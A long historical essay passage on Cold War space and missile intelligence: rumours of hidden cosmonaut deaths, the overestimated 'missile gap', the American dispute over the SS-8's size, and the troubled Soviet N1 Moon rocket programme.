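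Soviet publications themselves contributed to the rumours of dead cosmonauts. In 1959 the magazine *Ogoniok* showed several men testing high-altitude equipment, and Western writers assumed that they were secret cosmonauts. When none of them appeared in orbit, it was easy to believe that they had died in space. One of them, the parachutist Pyotr Dolgov, was said to have died there in October 1960, but he died in November 1962, when he struck his helmet while jumping from a balloon at about 25 kilometres.

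Korolev's engineers had anticipated some of this. They wanted to test the voice link from the last uncrewed Vostoks but feared that foreign listeners would mistake any speech for a cosmonaut's. They ruled out a countdown for that reason, and a solo singer because they thought the West would say a cosmonaut had gone mad. They sent up a tape of a choir instead. The precaution was sensible, but it did not stop the rumours.

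Denials did not stop the rumours of dead cosmonauts either. In 1959 the academician Anatoliy Blagonravov had told an American audience that there was no Soviet man-in-space programme as such. After Gagarin's flight, that statement and any later ones looked worthless. Titov, the second man in orbit, said in 1962 that the country had had no cosmonauts before Gagarin. He was telling the truth about who had flown, but his listeners had no particular reason to believe him. In 1963 the editor of *Izvestiya* called in two of the supposedly dead men and had them photographed. They also wrote to the New York newspaper that had reported their deaths, but it ignored them.

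The largest count of hidden cosmonaut deaths came in October 1967, six months after Komarov died on Soyuz 1. Julius Epstein, a researcher at the Hoover Institution in California, wrote in the *Houston Chronicle* that the Soviet Union had probably lost eleven other men in space. He said a classified document in the White House confirmed the number, and that American officials had agreed in January 1961 to keep such failures quiet. The Space Review notes that a CIA assessment of February 1968 discussed Komarov's death and its effect on the programme but did not endorse any such count.

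Epstein was right that Washington kept quiet about Soviet failures it had detected. But the Soviet Union could not have lost eleven men in space without launching them, and launches were what foreign radar and radio stations detected best. Those stations could have missed a rocket that exploded in its first seconds, but the archives show several failed Vostok launches before Gagarin's, all carrying dogs or dummies. Bondarenko and the men around Nedelin died in accidents on the ground, which foreign radar could not detect.

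## Overestimating Soviet missiles: the missile gap and the SS-8

The people who believed in dead cosmonauts had little more than rumour as evidence. American intelligence analysts had radar, intercepted telemetry and photographs from spy planes, yet they made a much more expensive mistake. From 1957 to 1960 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have between 50 and 500 ICBMs by the middle of 1961, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". It actually had four on launchers. While the analysts were correcting this error, they began to disagree about the size of a new missile, the SS-8. Some of them thought it was very large, and they gave up that view only after the Soviet army paraded one through Moscow.

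### From 500 missiles to four

The missile gap began with overestimates of Soviet bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers, a type that might reach the United States, and Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird. The Air Force worked from the floor space of the Bison factory, assumed that a second factory would open, and concluded that the Soviet Union could have about 500 such bombers by the early 1960s. The estimate seemed right because American studies of targets suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 to attack the United States.

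A group of CIA economists doubted the forecast because of the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. These ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The economists concluded that the factory was building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, and that output was only half what the forecast required. The Air Force replied that the economists had seen too few aircraft to be sure. Howard Stoertz, who helped to draft intelligence estimates from 1956, recalled in WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the expected bombers were not turning up in military units and did not seem to be leaving the factories. On Kaplan's account, after Sputnik flew, Air Force intelligence in effect replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

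The American agencies issued their forecasts in secret National Intelligence Estimates. These gave the agencies' agreed judgement, and any agency that dissented could add a footnote. The highest forecast, in December 1957, was of what was possible: the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 the agencies forecast for the first time what was probable, and settled on 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. They had begun to count launchers because a missile could not be fired without one.

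The table shows the forecasts for mid-1961. The last row comes from a study by the CIA's Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, who used later analysis of the whole Soviet programme. Their study is also in Bird and Bird's collection.

| Date of estimate | Agreed figure, or the CIA's own | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
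| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | about 200 | about 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | – | – |
| Now accepted | 4 | | |

Every forecast was too high until June 1961, when the Army and Navy correctly estimated "a few". The Soviet force grew later and more slowly than anyone had expected in February 1960. It had 38 launchers by mid-1962, against a forecast of 250 to 350, and 91 a year later, against 350 to 450.

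The agencies disagreed mainly about what Soviet leaders wanted. Most thought the Soviets would be content with enough missiles to deter an American attack, or to weaken one by striking first. The head of Air Force intelligence, Major General James Walsh, thought they wanted "decisive military superiority", which would let them dictate terms to the United States or destroy it with tolerable losses of their own. Walsh forecast 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964, according to an advance copy of the February 1960 conclusions in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*.

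Each service's figures also suited its budget. A large Soviet missile force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force ran, and a small one left more money for the Army and Navy. According to Kaplan, few people in the CIA took the low figures seriously, partly because of this motive and partly because the head of naval intelligence had for years refused to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. The Army and Navy figures were still the closest to the truth, which shows that a source's interest in an answer is a good reason to check it but does not make it false.

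### What Khrushchev claimed

Khrushchev deliberately encouraged the mistake. *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy*, by the CIA analysts Gallagher and Southard (1960), collects his public and private statements. In November 1957 he told the American publisher William Randolph Hearst Jr that his country had "the absolute weapon, perfect in every respect". He said he could launch ten or twenty satellites the next day just by replacing the warheads with instruments. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised serial production of ICBMs. In January 1960 he told the Soviet parliament that the country was several years ahead of all others in mass-producing them, but six months later it had only four on launchers.

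These claims were hard to dismiss because part of what he said was true. Sputnik had shown that the rocket existed and worked, but no foreigner could visit the factory. In June 1959 the CIA's Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led its work on Soviet missile production, reviewed his statements and accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

Gallagher and Southard read Khrushchev more closely and noticed that he had never claimed an advantage big enough to win a nuclear war with acceptable losses. In June 1959 he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the Soviet Union spent 30 billion roubles on missiles over the next five or six years, it could destroy every industrial centre in the United States and Europe. He added that he was talking about potential. A leader who already had such a force would hardly have described it as something he could afford to buy. But Gallagher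 and Southard were studying his intentions, and they took the rapid growth of his missile force for granted.

### How the estimators got their numbers

Stoertz reviewed the episode in November 1968 for the CIA, which was preparing to brief a new president. His paper survives in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He thought the basic problem was that the analysts knew a great deal about Soviet missile tests but almost nothing about deployment, and had little American experience of missiles to guide them.

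Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that wrote the estimates, made the same distinction in a draft briefing he dictated in February 1961, which Stoertz attached to his review. Kent was fairly confident about the missile's range, engines and guidance, but the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that he would have preferred to give no numbers. He gave them because the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer, and because defence planners needed numbers to plan with.

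Stoertz says that the successful tests and space launches of the R-7, or SS-6, gave little hint of how hard the missile might be to produce and deploy in quantity. It performed well in flight, and the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) puts its reliability there at about 80 per cent over the three years to mid-1960. But according to the same estimate, each missile needed a railway line and enough stored propellant to fill at least five large tank wagons.

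The number of tests was a better clue, and several people misread it. By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six ICBM launches. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the company that made the Atlas, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that this could not be right. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for service, so a country about to deploy a hundred missiles must have carried out more than six. Lanphier's logic was sound, but he decided that the CIA had missed some tests, when he could have concluded that the Soviet Union was not about to deploy a hundred missiles. An interagency committee searched for missing tests and found none. Its best guess was that Lanphier's sources in the Air Force had also counted shorter-range missiles.

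A year later a panel of outside missile experts, under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, came closer to the right conclusion. The panel had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests by then, but there had been 25. It concluded that the programme was "deliberate", which contradicted the earlier belief in a crash effort. The slow testing led the panel to change the date of the expected build-up but not its scale, and it still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962.

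The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) explains how analysts reached the February 1960 estimate. They started from what they thought the Soviet Union needed, and asked how many missiles it would need on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites in one salvo. They calculated 225 if the missile was as good as the evidence allowed, and 470 if it was as bad as the evidence allowed. To destroy the protected sites as well, the Soviets would need between 480 and 1,340, and the analysts doubted that they would try for that many.

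Then they considered what Soviet industry could supply. They imagined one large factory increasing its output to 15 missiles a month, and construction crews increasing theirs to nine launchers a month. That gave 140 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. A second factory raised the total to 200.

The low end of the 140 to 200 range assumed one factory and the high end assumed two. Neither allowed for the possibility that Soviet leaders had decided against a large force of this missile, so the range was less cautious than it looked. The analysts also made no allowance for serious breakdowns or bottlenecks, although they acknowledged that such delays were usual. They later concluded that the Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and to press on with better ones. The force stayed small and roughly level until the second generation arrived in 1962,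 instead of growing steadily as the analysts had projected.

### When does finding nothing count?

By early 1960 nobody had found an operational launch site, but the Air Force had a long list of suspected ones. It briefed senior officials on its conclusions but did not give the underlying evidence to the specialist committee on missiles. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to ask for it in writing. The committee set up a group with members from the CIA, the NSA and the three services to go through the evidence, according to an NSA memoir that the Department of Defense has released.

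The group reported in April 1960, after examining about 95 places. It confirmed one launch site, the test range at Tyuratam. It found no probable sites and four possible ones, could not decide about twelve, and judged the rest doubtful or rejected them.

According to Stoertz, the estimators' rule was that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean a lack of deployment. Whether they were right depends on how hard they had looked and what they were looking for.

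Suppose that the Soviet Union has ten launch sites, placed independently of one another, and that photographs cover a fraction c of the areas where sites could be. Each site has a chance of 1 − c of escaping the camera. The chance that all ten escape is

(1 − c)¹⁰

If the photographs cover a tenth of the possible areas, the chance of missing all ten sites is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. Finding nothing is then weak evidence that there are no sites. If the photographs cover half the areas, the chance of missing all ten falls to about 0.1 per cent. An analyst who first thought ten sites and no sites equally likely should, after finding nothing, put the chance of ten at about 26 per cent in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second.

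The CIA economists had used similar reasoning on the Bison. If the factory had numbered its bombers in tens, half would have had numbers ending in 5 to 9. The chance of seeing ten different bombers without any of those endings would have been about one in a thousand.

The estimators' rule was a fair defence of forecasting a few sites, but a poor one for forecasting nearly 200 launchers. By 1961 the analysts thought the Soviets would probably group their launchers in complexes of four or six, so a force of 140 to 200 launchers would have filled 23 to 50 complexes. Even with only 23 complexes, clear photographs of a tenth of the possible areas would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of missing them all.

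Clustering makes it easier to miss every launcher. If ten launchers stand in two complexes, photographs of half the areas will miss all ten a quarter of the time. If all ten stand together, the photographs will miss them half the time.

Concealment has the same effect. Suppose interpreters recognise only one in five of the sites in their photographs. With half the areas covered, each site then has a one in ten chance of discovery, and the chance of finding none of the ten rises back to 35 per cent. Hiding all the sites in the same way makes the problem worse, since a method that fools the interpreters once will probably fool them every time. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the Soviets have such a method, the chance of finding nothing never drops below 10 per cent, however many photographs the interpreters study.

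The real Soviet force consisted of one complex, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, which was among the group's four possible sites. An American satellite photographed it in December 1960, but analysts did not firmly identify it until another satellite passed over in 1962. Anyone who had argued in 1960 that the Soviets had no operational launchers would have been wrong.

Some officers took the argument from concealment much further. Kaplan describes briefings in which the intelligence staff of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, maintained that the Soviets were already hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. An analyst who believes this can never learn anything from a photograph of empty countryside, because the countryside would look the same if missiles were well hidden there.

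Inlow found that looking for the builders was a better test. Using information from American contractors, he estimated that deploying 500 missiles on the forecast schedule would take many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. Spy planes had not flown over enough of the country to rule out undiscovered launch sites, but that could not explain the missing workers, because so large an effort should have left many other kinds of signs.

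These doubts lowered the estimates without overturning them. Dulles and his staff had come to believe the old forecast was wrong, but Kaplan notes that it was the only one they had and that they did not know where to find the data for another.

### The correction of 1961

The obvious remedy was to photograph more of the country. President Eisenhower had stopped U-2 spy plane flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet protests. The flights resumed but ended after 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose targets included Plesetsk. In October Proctor reported that he could not yet foresee a breakthrough.

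The first successful CORONA satellite returned film in August 1960, with more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. After the explosion that killed Marshal Nedelin, American analysts noticed an unusual number of aircraft flying to the test range from Moscow and Dnepropetrovsk and gradually worked out that a new kind of ICBM had blown up. When this missile, the SS-7, began to fly in February 1961, they had to reconsider the main assumption behind their forecasts, because a Soviet government with a better missile on the way had good reason not to build many of the old one.

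In April 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, began secretly meeting British and American officers. He told them that the great Soviet missile force was a bluff and that Khrushchev had almost nothing. This made Inlow realise that after three years of urgent work the Americans' evidence on deployment "really hadn't been much".

Even so, the estimators were cautious about relying on one man. In June 1961 they agreed on a figure of 50 to 100 launchers. They had now looked at about 100 suspected areas and confirmed none outside the test range. In the CIA's text of the estimate, they said they could not tell whether they had searched too little of the country or there was not much to find. The second explanation was correct, and a footnote supported it by reporting that Soviet officers had dismissed claims of hundreds of ICBMs as "idle talk". The estimators did not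 name the source, but the remark matches what Penkovskiy had told them.

The decisive evidence came from satellite photographs taken that June and July. They showed two complexes for the new missiles, and showed that other suspected sites were either not missile sites or at an early stage of construction. In September the Hyland panel concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 operational launch pads. On 21 September the agencies issued a new estimate of 10 to 25 and predicted little growth in the coming months. That was still too high, and the Air Force continued to dissent, arguing for a higher number. But three kinds of evidence were now consistent with each other, and each had a different weakness. Penkovskiy might have been lying or misinformed, the test launches did not show how many missiles were deployed, and the photographs did not cover everything.

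### Elections, missile orders and Cuba

The estimates were secret, but fragments leaked. Journalists and senators compared the missiles the Soviet Union might have with those the United States planned to have, including 24 Atlas missiles in 1960 and 65 in 1961. Military Wiki traces the phrase "missile gap" to a statement by Senator John F. Kennedy in August 1958. The following year the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote of as many as 1,500 Soviet missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones.

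Eisenhower was not convinced. He had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that it had rested on false assumptions about Soviet production, including the existence of a second factory. But the president could not explain his confidence in public without revealing the U-2. Senator Stuart Symington, who had heard from Lanphier that the CIA was missing Soviet tests, wrote to warn Eisenhower that he was being misled.

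In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, made matters worse by saying that there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. The change was sensible, but it sounded like a trick to suspicious senators. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a hearing a week later, wanted to know why the basis for the estimates had changed. So American as well as Soviet secrecy prolonged the error. Kennedy won the presidency that November by about 0.2 per cent of the popular vote. The missile gap may have helped him, but so may almost any other issue in an election that close.

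Experts outside the government had the same trouble. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tried to allow for doubt by repeating their calculations with 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500, which they thought was more than reasonable. They did not know that other agencies expected 50, because RAND received only the Air Force's figures. The true number was outside the range they tested.

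The fear also shaped what the United States built. Bird and Bird say that Sputnik and the first ICBM test led the country to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959, the gap was in America's favour. Carl Kaysen, an adviser in Kennedy's White House, asked whether the planned missile force was too large, since the planners had relied on an exaggerated estimate, and whether it might provoke the Soviets to build more. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, reports that he had little effect and that officials settled in November on 1,200 ICBMs. The United States eventually deployed just over 1,000, even though the estimate that had helped to justify the plans had been abandoned. The missile gap was only part of the reason for such a large force, because the Air Force had wanted several thousand ICBMs and many in Congress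 supported it.

The exposure came while Khrushchev was pressing the Western powers to leave West Berlin, partly with the threat of his supposed missiles. Alsop published the gist of the new estimate on 25 September 1961, four days after the agencies had approved it. On 21 October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a Berlin settlement four days earlier, so the speech cannot have caused that retreat, though Alsop's column may have contributed.

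In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. The Soviet Union was short of ICBMs but had plenty of shorter-range missiles, which could reach the United States from there. Many historians think he was trying to make up cheaply for the weakness the Americans had just exposed. In his memoirs he said his main aim was to protect Cuba from invasion, but he acknowledged that the missiles would have evened up the balance of power. Both motives were probably real. Exposing his bluff therefore removed one danger, but it may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis, which was more dangerous.

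Penkovskiy had also warned that the Soviet Union was putting an enormous effort into missiles and would one day have a great many. He was right about that too. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

### How big was the SS-8?

On 9 April 1961, two months after the first flight of the SS-7, the Soviets launched another new ICBM. American analysts had expected the SS-7 because the old missile was so clumsy, and they soon agreed that the SS-7 was a smaller replacement for it. They had not expected a third type, which they named the SS-8. Brandwein recounts in *The SS-8 Controversy* that they could not see why anyone would develop two new ICBMs at almost the same time.

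One group, whose main support was in the Air Force, argued that the SS-8 must be even bigger than the SS-6. The Soviets already had a small missile, the SS-7, so the group reasoned that they now needed a very large one to carry a bomb of tens of megatons or a heavier spacecraft. The SS-8's flight path, traced backwards, led close to the SS-6's launcher at Tyuratam. Photographs showed a massive platform there beside a huge pit, and everyone agreed that it could probably take a larger rocket.

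In October 1961 the Soviets fired two missiles far into the Pacific. American instruments briefly recorded the glow of one nose cone as it fell through the atmosphere. Scientists working for the Air Force used this record and telemetry to calculate how much the air had slowed the nose cone, and from that estimated its weight at about 25,000 pounds, enough for a bomb of around 100 megatons. Within weeks Khrushchev was talking about a "global rocket", and a Soviet marshal said that the rockets in the Pacific trials could deliver 100 megatons.

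But the calculation depended on the shape of the nose cone, which nobody had seen. Air slows a falling object by an amount that depends on its weight, width and shape together. The scientists had assumed a simple cone with a rounded tip. If the Soviets used a more complicated shape, as American designers preferred, the figure of 25,000 pounds was worthless.

Other evidence suggested a small missile. Telemetry from the second stage closely resembled that from a stage the Soviets had used to send a probe towards Venus. That stage's engine had a thrust of about 65,000 pounds, far too little for a 25,000-pound payload. The launches also came surprisingly close together. In June 1961 the fifth flight followed the fourth by three days. If the SS-8 used the SS-6's pad, as those who thought it was a giant missile supposed, then crews had launched the first SS-8 from that pad on 9 April and Gagarin's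 quite different rocket on 12 April.

Each side drew a great deal from one small clue, how the engine shut down. Contractors had noticed that after shut-down, pressure takes longer to fall to zero in a large rocket engine than in a small one. They plotted shut-down time against thrust for many American engines and for some Soviet ones whose thrust they knew. The points lay close to a smooth curve, which ran from 0.09 seconds at 16,000 pounds of thrust to 0.54 seconds at 1,500,000 pounds. The SS-8's second-stage engine always took between 0.16 and 0.18 seconds, which on the curve meant a thrust of between 45,000 and 100,000 pounds.

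The curve was steep, so the thrust estimate depended heavily on the measured shut-down time. If a simple power law joins the curve's two ends, doubling the time implies nearly six times the thrust. Those who thought the missile was a giant had the stronger objection that no law of physics connects shut-down time to thrust, because the time depends on the valves that cut off the propellant. They produced test records of an Atlas engine that, with a new valve, had shut down in a fraction of the usual time. This proved that a large engine could stop quickly, but not that the Soviet one did, and those who thought the missile was small could cite several other weak clues to its size.

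Early in 1963 the agencies gave up trying to agree and told policymakers that the SS-8 was either small, weighing about 160,000 pounds with a 3,500-pound warhead, or large, weighing 660,000 pounds with a 17,500-pound warhead. Brandwein calls this a terrible way to write an estimate, but it reflected the uncertainty in the evidence, which the earlier range of 140 to 200 missiles had not.

In the spring, the two sides argued for three days before the agencies' own missile committee in Huntsville, Alabama, but neither changed its view. The deadlock broke that summer, after six civilian scientists under Marvin Stern, an aviation executive, spent a week in Los Angeles working almost entirely on the evidence. They agreed that the Soviet Union probably wanted a very large missile, but they did not believe that the SS-8 was as large as the Air Force suggested. If the engine was as small as it appeared,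 they said, the payload could be only 4,000 to 5,000 pounds. The Hyland panel agreed in September. In October the agencies recorded the SS-8 as small, with a footnote in which the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency maintained that its nose cone weighed 10,000 pounds or slightly more.

Brandwein concluded from this that when two determined groups have argued for too long to change their minds, a respected outsider should decide, with enough time to study the data. The missile gap suggests a limit to that advice. The Hyland panel of 1959 was just as eminent and as far outside the dispute, but it still expected 400 to 500 Soviet missiles by late 1962. It had almost no data on deployment, whereas the 1963 panels had measurements from the missile itself.

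In November 1964 the Soviet army drove a new ICBM through Moscow in its annual parade. Its size and shape matched only one missile on the American list, the SS-8. Its nose cone could weigh no more than 3,000 to 4,000 pounds, and those who had argued that the SS-8 was a giant missile gave in.

Brandwein's other lesson is that analysts should follow the data even where it contradicts what they think the other side needs. Stern's panel found that the evidence on the SS-7 was no better than the evidence on the SS-8. Analysts had agreed that the SS-7 was small because they had been expecting a small missile. Brandwein thinks that if the SS-8 had flown first, the great argument might have been about the SS-7 instead.

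The dispute had started over why the Soviet Union had two new missiles. It had two because it had two rival design bureaus. The SS-7 was Yangel's R-16 and the SS-8 was Korolev's R-9. The Americans should have looked for a second designer rather than a second mission. Those who had argued for a giant missile were right that the Soviets wanted a very heavy ICBM. Yangel's bureau was building it, and it first flew in late 1963. The Americans called it the SS-9.

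## The N1 Moon rocket: rival designers, untested engines and four failures

The R-9, the missile that American analysts argued over as the SS-8, also caused a dispute between Soviet designers. Korolev tried and failed to take its engine contract away from Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines. They soon disagreed over the N1, a much bigger rocket with which Korolev hoped to land a cosmonaut on the Moon. The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972, and every flight failed before the first stage had finished burning. The government abandoned the rocket in May 1974.

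### A late decision

Korolev won approval for a giant rocket in June 1960, nearly a year before President Kennedy announced the goal of an American Moon landing, but there was no agreed use for it. To win support, he offered the armed forces "space battle stations" and later a belt of hundreds of military satellites. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, quotes a general who wanted to know what military use a 75-tonne spaceship could have. Several decrees ordered the missile forces to find a use, but they never found one.

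Soviet leaders did not answer Kennedy for three years. Korolev thought his own success was partly to blame, according to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*. The Soviet Union was still achieving space firsts with the R-7, so the Kremlin saw little reason to pay for a larger rocket. In May 1964 Korolev warned Leonid Brezhnev, who then supervised the space programme for the party, that the United States had already overtaken the Soviet Union.

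Khrushchev agreed to a Moon landing on 17 July 1964, and a secret decree followed on 3 August. Siddiqi found a draft of the decree in a Moscow archive and published its details in *A secret uncovered* (2004). It called for a crewed flight around the Moon by 1966 and a landing in 1967 or 1968. This gave Soviet engineers three or four years to achieve a landing, compared with the more than eight years Kennedy had given American engineers.

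The planners were just as optimistic about money. They budgeted 700 million roubles for the landing, including the rocket and its launch pad. By the start of 1973 the N1 and its lunar craft had cost 2.4 billion, more than three times as much, and no cosmonaut had landed on the Moon. Siddiqi suspects that the designers played down the cost because the party, the government and above all the armed forces were lukewarm about the project.

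In 1963 Korolev planned to launch three N1s and join their payloads in Earth orbit. By the following summer his bureau had decided to use one rocket, as the Americans were doing. Two cosmonauts would travel to lunar orbit, and one would go down to the surface in a small lander. The N1 as designed could not lift all this, so the designers added six engines to the 24 planned for the first stage and made other changes, raising the payload from 75 tonnes to 93.

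Khrushchev fell from power ten weeks after the decree. He had approved the landing, but the N1 was built, flown and abandoned under his successors.

### The quarrel over propellants

A rocket carries both a fuel and an oxidiser to burn it with. Korolev wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen, which give more push for each tonne burned. But liquid oxygen boils at −183°C, so a missile cannot stand ready with full tanks. Glushko had come to prefer nitrogen tetroxide and a hydrazine fuel called UDMH. These are liquid at ordinary temperatures and ignite on contact with each other, which suited the missile forces. They are also very poisonous, and the R-16 that killed Marshal Nedelin used the same kind of propellants.

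Glushko had a commercial motive, since he could offer the same engine for the N1 and for missiles. He also had a sound technical motive. In the early 1950s he had tried to build a large single-chamber liquid-oxygen engine, but rapid pressure oscillations made one model after another explode on the test stand.

Korolev's answer was a new type of engine, the closed-circuit engine. An ordinary rocket engine burns some of its propellant separately to drive the pumps and discards the exhaust. In a closed-circuit engine, this exhaust flows into the main combustion chamber, where it adds thrust. American engineers had avoided the design because they thought it was beyond the technology of the time.

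In July 1962 a commission under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, spent two weeks on the choice of propellants. Korolev put the price of UDMH at about 2,140 roubles a tonne and that of kerosene at about 80. Glushko replied that keeping oxygen cold would use up the savings. Both men also cited the American programme, which was fairly open. Korolev counted 19 large American engines that burned liquid oxygen and only two that used nitrogen tetroxide, while Glushko pointed out that the newest version of the Titan missile was changing to nitrogen tetroxide.

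The commission voted unanimously for Korolev. Glushko refused to build oxygen engines for the N1. Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his country house but could not reconcile them. The engine contract went to Nikolai Kuznetsov's bureau in Kuibyshev, which made aircraft engines and had never flown a rocket engine.

Siddiqi thinks these decisions doomed the N1, though the choice of propellants was not obviously wrong. Korolev's case on payload and cost was stronger, and Kuznetsov's engines proved very efficient. The damage came from splitting the industry. Glushko's missile engines took up most of the country's main test site, and Kuznetsov got test stands late and on a small budget. Glushko also kept asking the government to reopen the question. He and Vladimir Chelomei proposed a rival Moon rocket, and the government paid for work on it until 1968, when more than 500 organisations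 were already working on the N1.

### Two separate Moon programmes

Chelomei, who had hired Khrushchev's son Sergei in 1958, already had his own Moon project. The 1964 decree gave him the flight around the Moon. One cosmonaut was to fly in a small ship called the LK-1, launched on Chelomei's UR-500 rocket, later known as the Proton.

Chelomei lost his protector when Khrushchev fell from power. Officials who inspected Chelomei's bureau in September 1965 found wooden models of the LK-1. The next day, Korolev's engineers showed them at least ten metal models of the Soyuz, their new crewed ship. In October the government cancelled the LK-1 and told Korolev to build the spacecraft for the flight around the Moon and Chelomei to supply the rocket.

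In *Challenge to Apollo*, his history for NASA, Siddiqi likens this to the Americans running two lunar programmes at once, each with its own rocket and ship. Korolev had asked for a single programme built around the N1. The leadership wanted an achievement to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution in November 1967, and a landing could not be ready by then.

Korolev could also put loyalty before engineering. His own specialists had designed a guidance system for the new ship when Nikolai Pilyugin, a friend and ally of twenty years, demanded the work. Pilyugin's system was heavier and used more power, and Korolev's engineers warned that it would delay the project by two or three years. Korolev chose it anyway because he felt he could not be disloyal to Pilyugin.

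Korolev died during surgery in January 1966, aged 59, and his deputy Vasily Mishin took over the bureau. Mishin inherited an underfunded rocket that was already late, and he had little of Korolev's standing with ministers or the other chief designers.

### Soyuz 1 and the Zond flights

Both Moon programmes depended on versions of the Soyuz, and its first test flights went badly. According to Invention & Technology, one exploded on the pad, another had to be destroyed during re-entry to keep it from landing in China, and a third came down in the Aral Sea.

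In April 1967 the Soviet Union planned to launch two crewed Soyuz ships and dock them so that two cosmonauts could cross from one to the other. Vladimir Komarov launched first, alone. One of his ship's solar panels did not open, which left it short of power, and the second ship stayed on the ground. After a day Komarov steered the Soyuz back into the atmosphere. The main parachute failed to deploy, the reserve became tangled with it, and Komarov died when the cabin hit the ground.

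Accounts differ on how plainly anyone had warned against the flight. In the best-known one, Venyamin Russayev, a retired KGB officer, said decades later that Gagarin and a group of engineers had listed 203 faults in a memorandum that nobody dared to pass up to Brezhnev. No copy has surfaced, and historians of the programme have doubted the story. The people in charge could tell without such a memorandum that the ship was not ready. A list of known faults might not have saved Komarov anyway, because the parachutes had passed extensive drop tests from aircraft.

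The ship for the flight around the Moon was a stripped-down Soyuz, which flew under the vague name Zond. Its hardest task was re-entering the atmosphere, which a craft returning from the Moon meets at about 11 kilometres a second. Zond had to enter through a corridor about ten kilometres deep, lose some speed, skip back into space and then come in again as if from Earth orbit. The deceleration could kill the crew if it came in too low, and if it came in too high it would bounce away and they would run out of oxygen.

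Two launches failed in the autumn of 1967 because of engine trouble on the Proton rocket. In March 1968 Zond 4 flew as far out as the Moon, but in the opposite direction. It came back too steeply, and a ground controller blew it up. Zond 5 carried two turtles around the Moon in September. It also returned too steeply and fell into the Indian Ocean, with the turtles still alive. In November Zond 6 flew the double entry into the atmosphere correctly, but a crew would almost certainly have died, because a faulty gasket had let the air out of the cabin and the craft crashed after its parachute malfunctioned.

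No flight had yet gone right from start to finish, so Invention & Technology is generous when it argues that these flights had together proved everything a crew would need and that cosmonauts might have gone on the next one. Three Americans orbited the Moon in Apollo 8 that December. The first fully successful Zond flew in August 1969, a month after the American landing. Siddiqi counts twelve launches between 1967 and 1970, and Soviet officials never judged the craft safe enough for a crew.

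### Thirty engines

The complete N1 stood 105 metres tall and weighed about 2,800 tonnes, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The N1 Moon rocket*. Its first stage had thirty engines, with 24 in an outer ring and six in the middle. The second stage had eight engines and the third had four. Two smaller stages above them were to send the lunar craft to the Moon and brake it into orbit there.

The N1 had more thrust at lift-off than the American Saturn V but could carry less. Its designers aimed for about 95 tonnes in low Earth orbit, while the Saturn V could carry well over 100. Air & Space Magazine explains that Soviet engineers had not yet mastered liquid hydrogen, the light and powerful fuel of the Saturn's upper stages. They had not mastered very large engines either, so the N1 needed thirty engines to the Saturn V's five.

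So many engines are a problem even if each is good. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that every engine works in 99 per cent of launches and that they fail independently of each other. The chance that all thirty work is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

so about one launch in four would suffer at least one engine failure. With five engines of the same quality, it would be one launch in twenty.

The N1 was designed to fly even if some of its thirty first-stage engines failed. An automatic system called KORD monitored each engine's pressures, temperature and pump speed. If an engine seemed about to fail, KORD shut it down, along with the one opposite to keep the thrust even. The first stage could still do its job with two of these pairs shut down. In the illustration, the rocket is then lost only if engines fail in three or more of the fifteen pairs, which happens in about three launches in a thousand. In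 theory, thirty engines with this protection are safer than five without it.

But the calculation assumes that a failing engine stops without damaging anything around it. If one failure in five is an explosion that wrecks nearby engines and pipes, KORD cannot help in those cases, and the chance of a successful first stage drops from 99.7 per cent to about 94 per cent. A fault in KORD itself could also shut down healthy engines, and the N1 suffered both kinds of failure.

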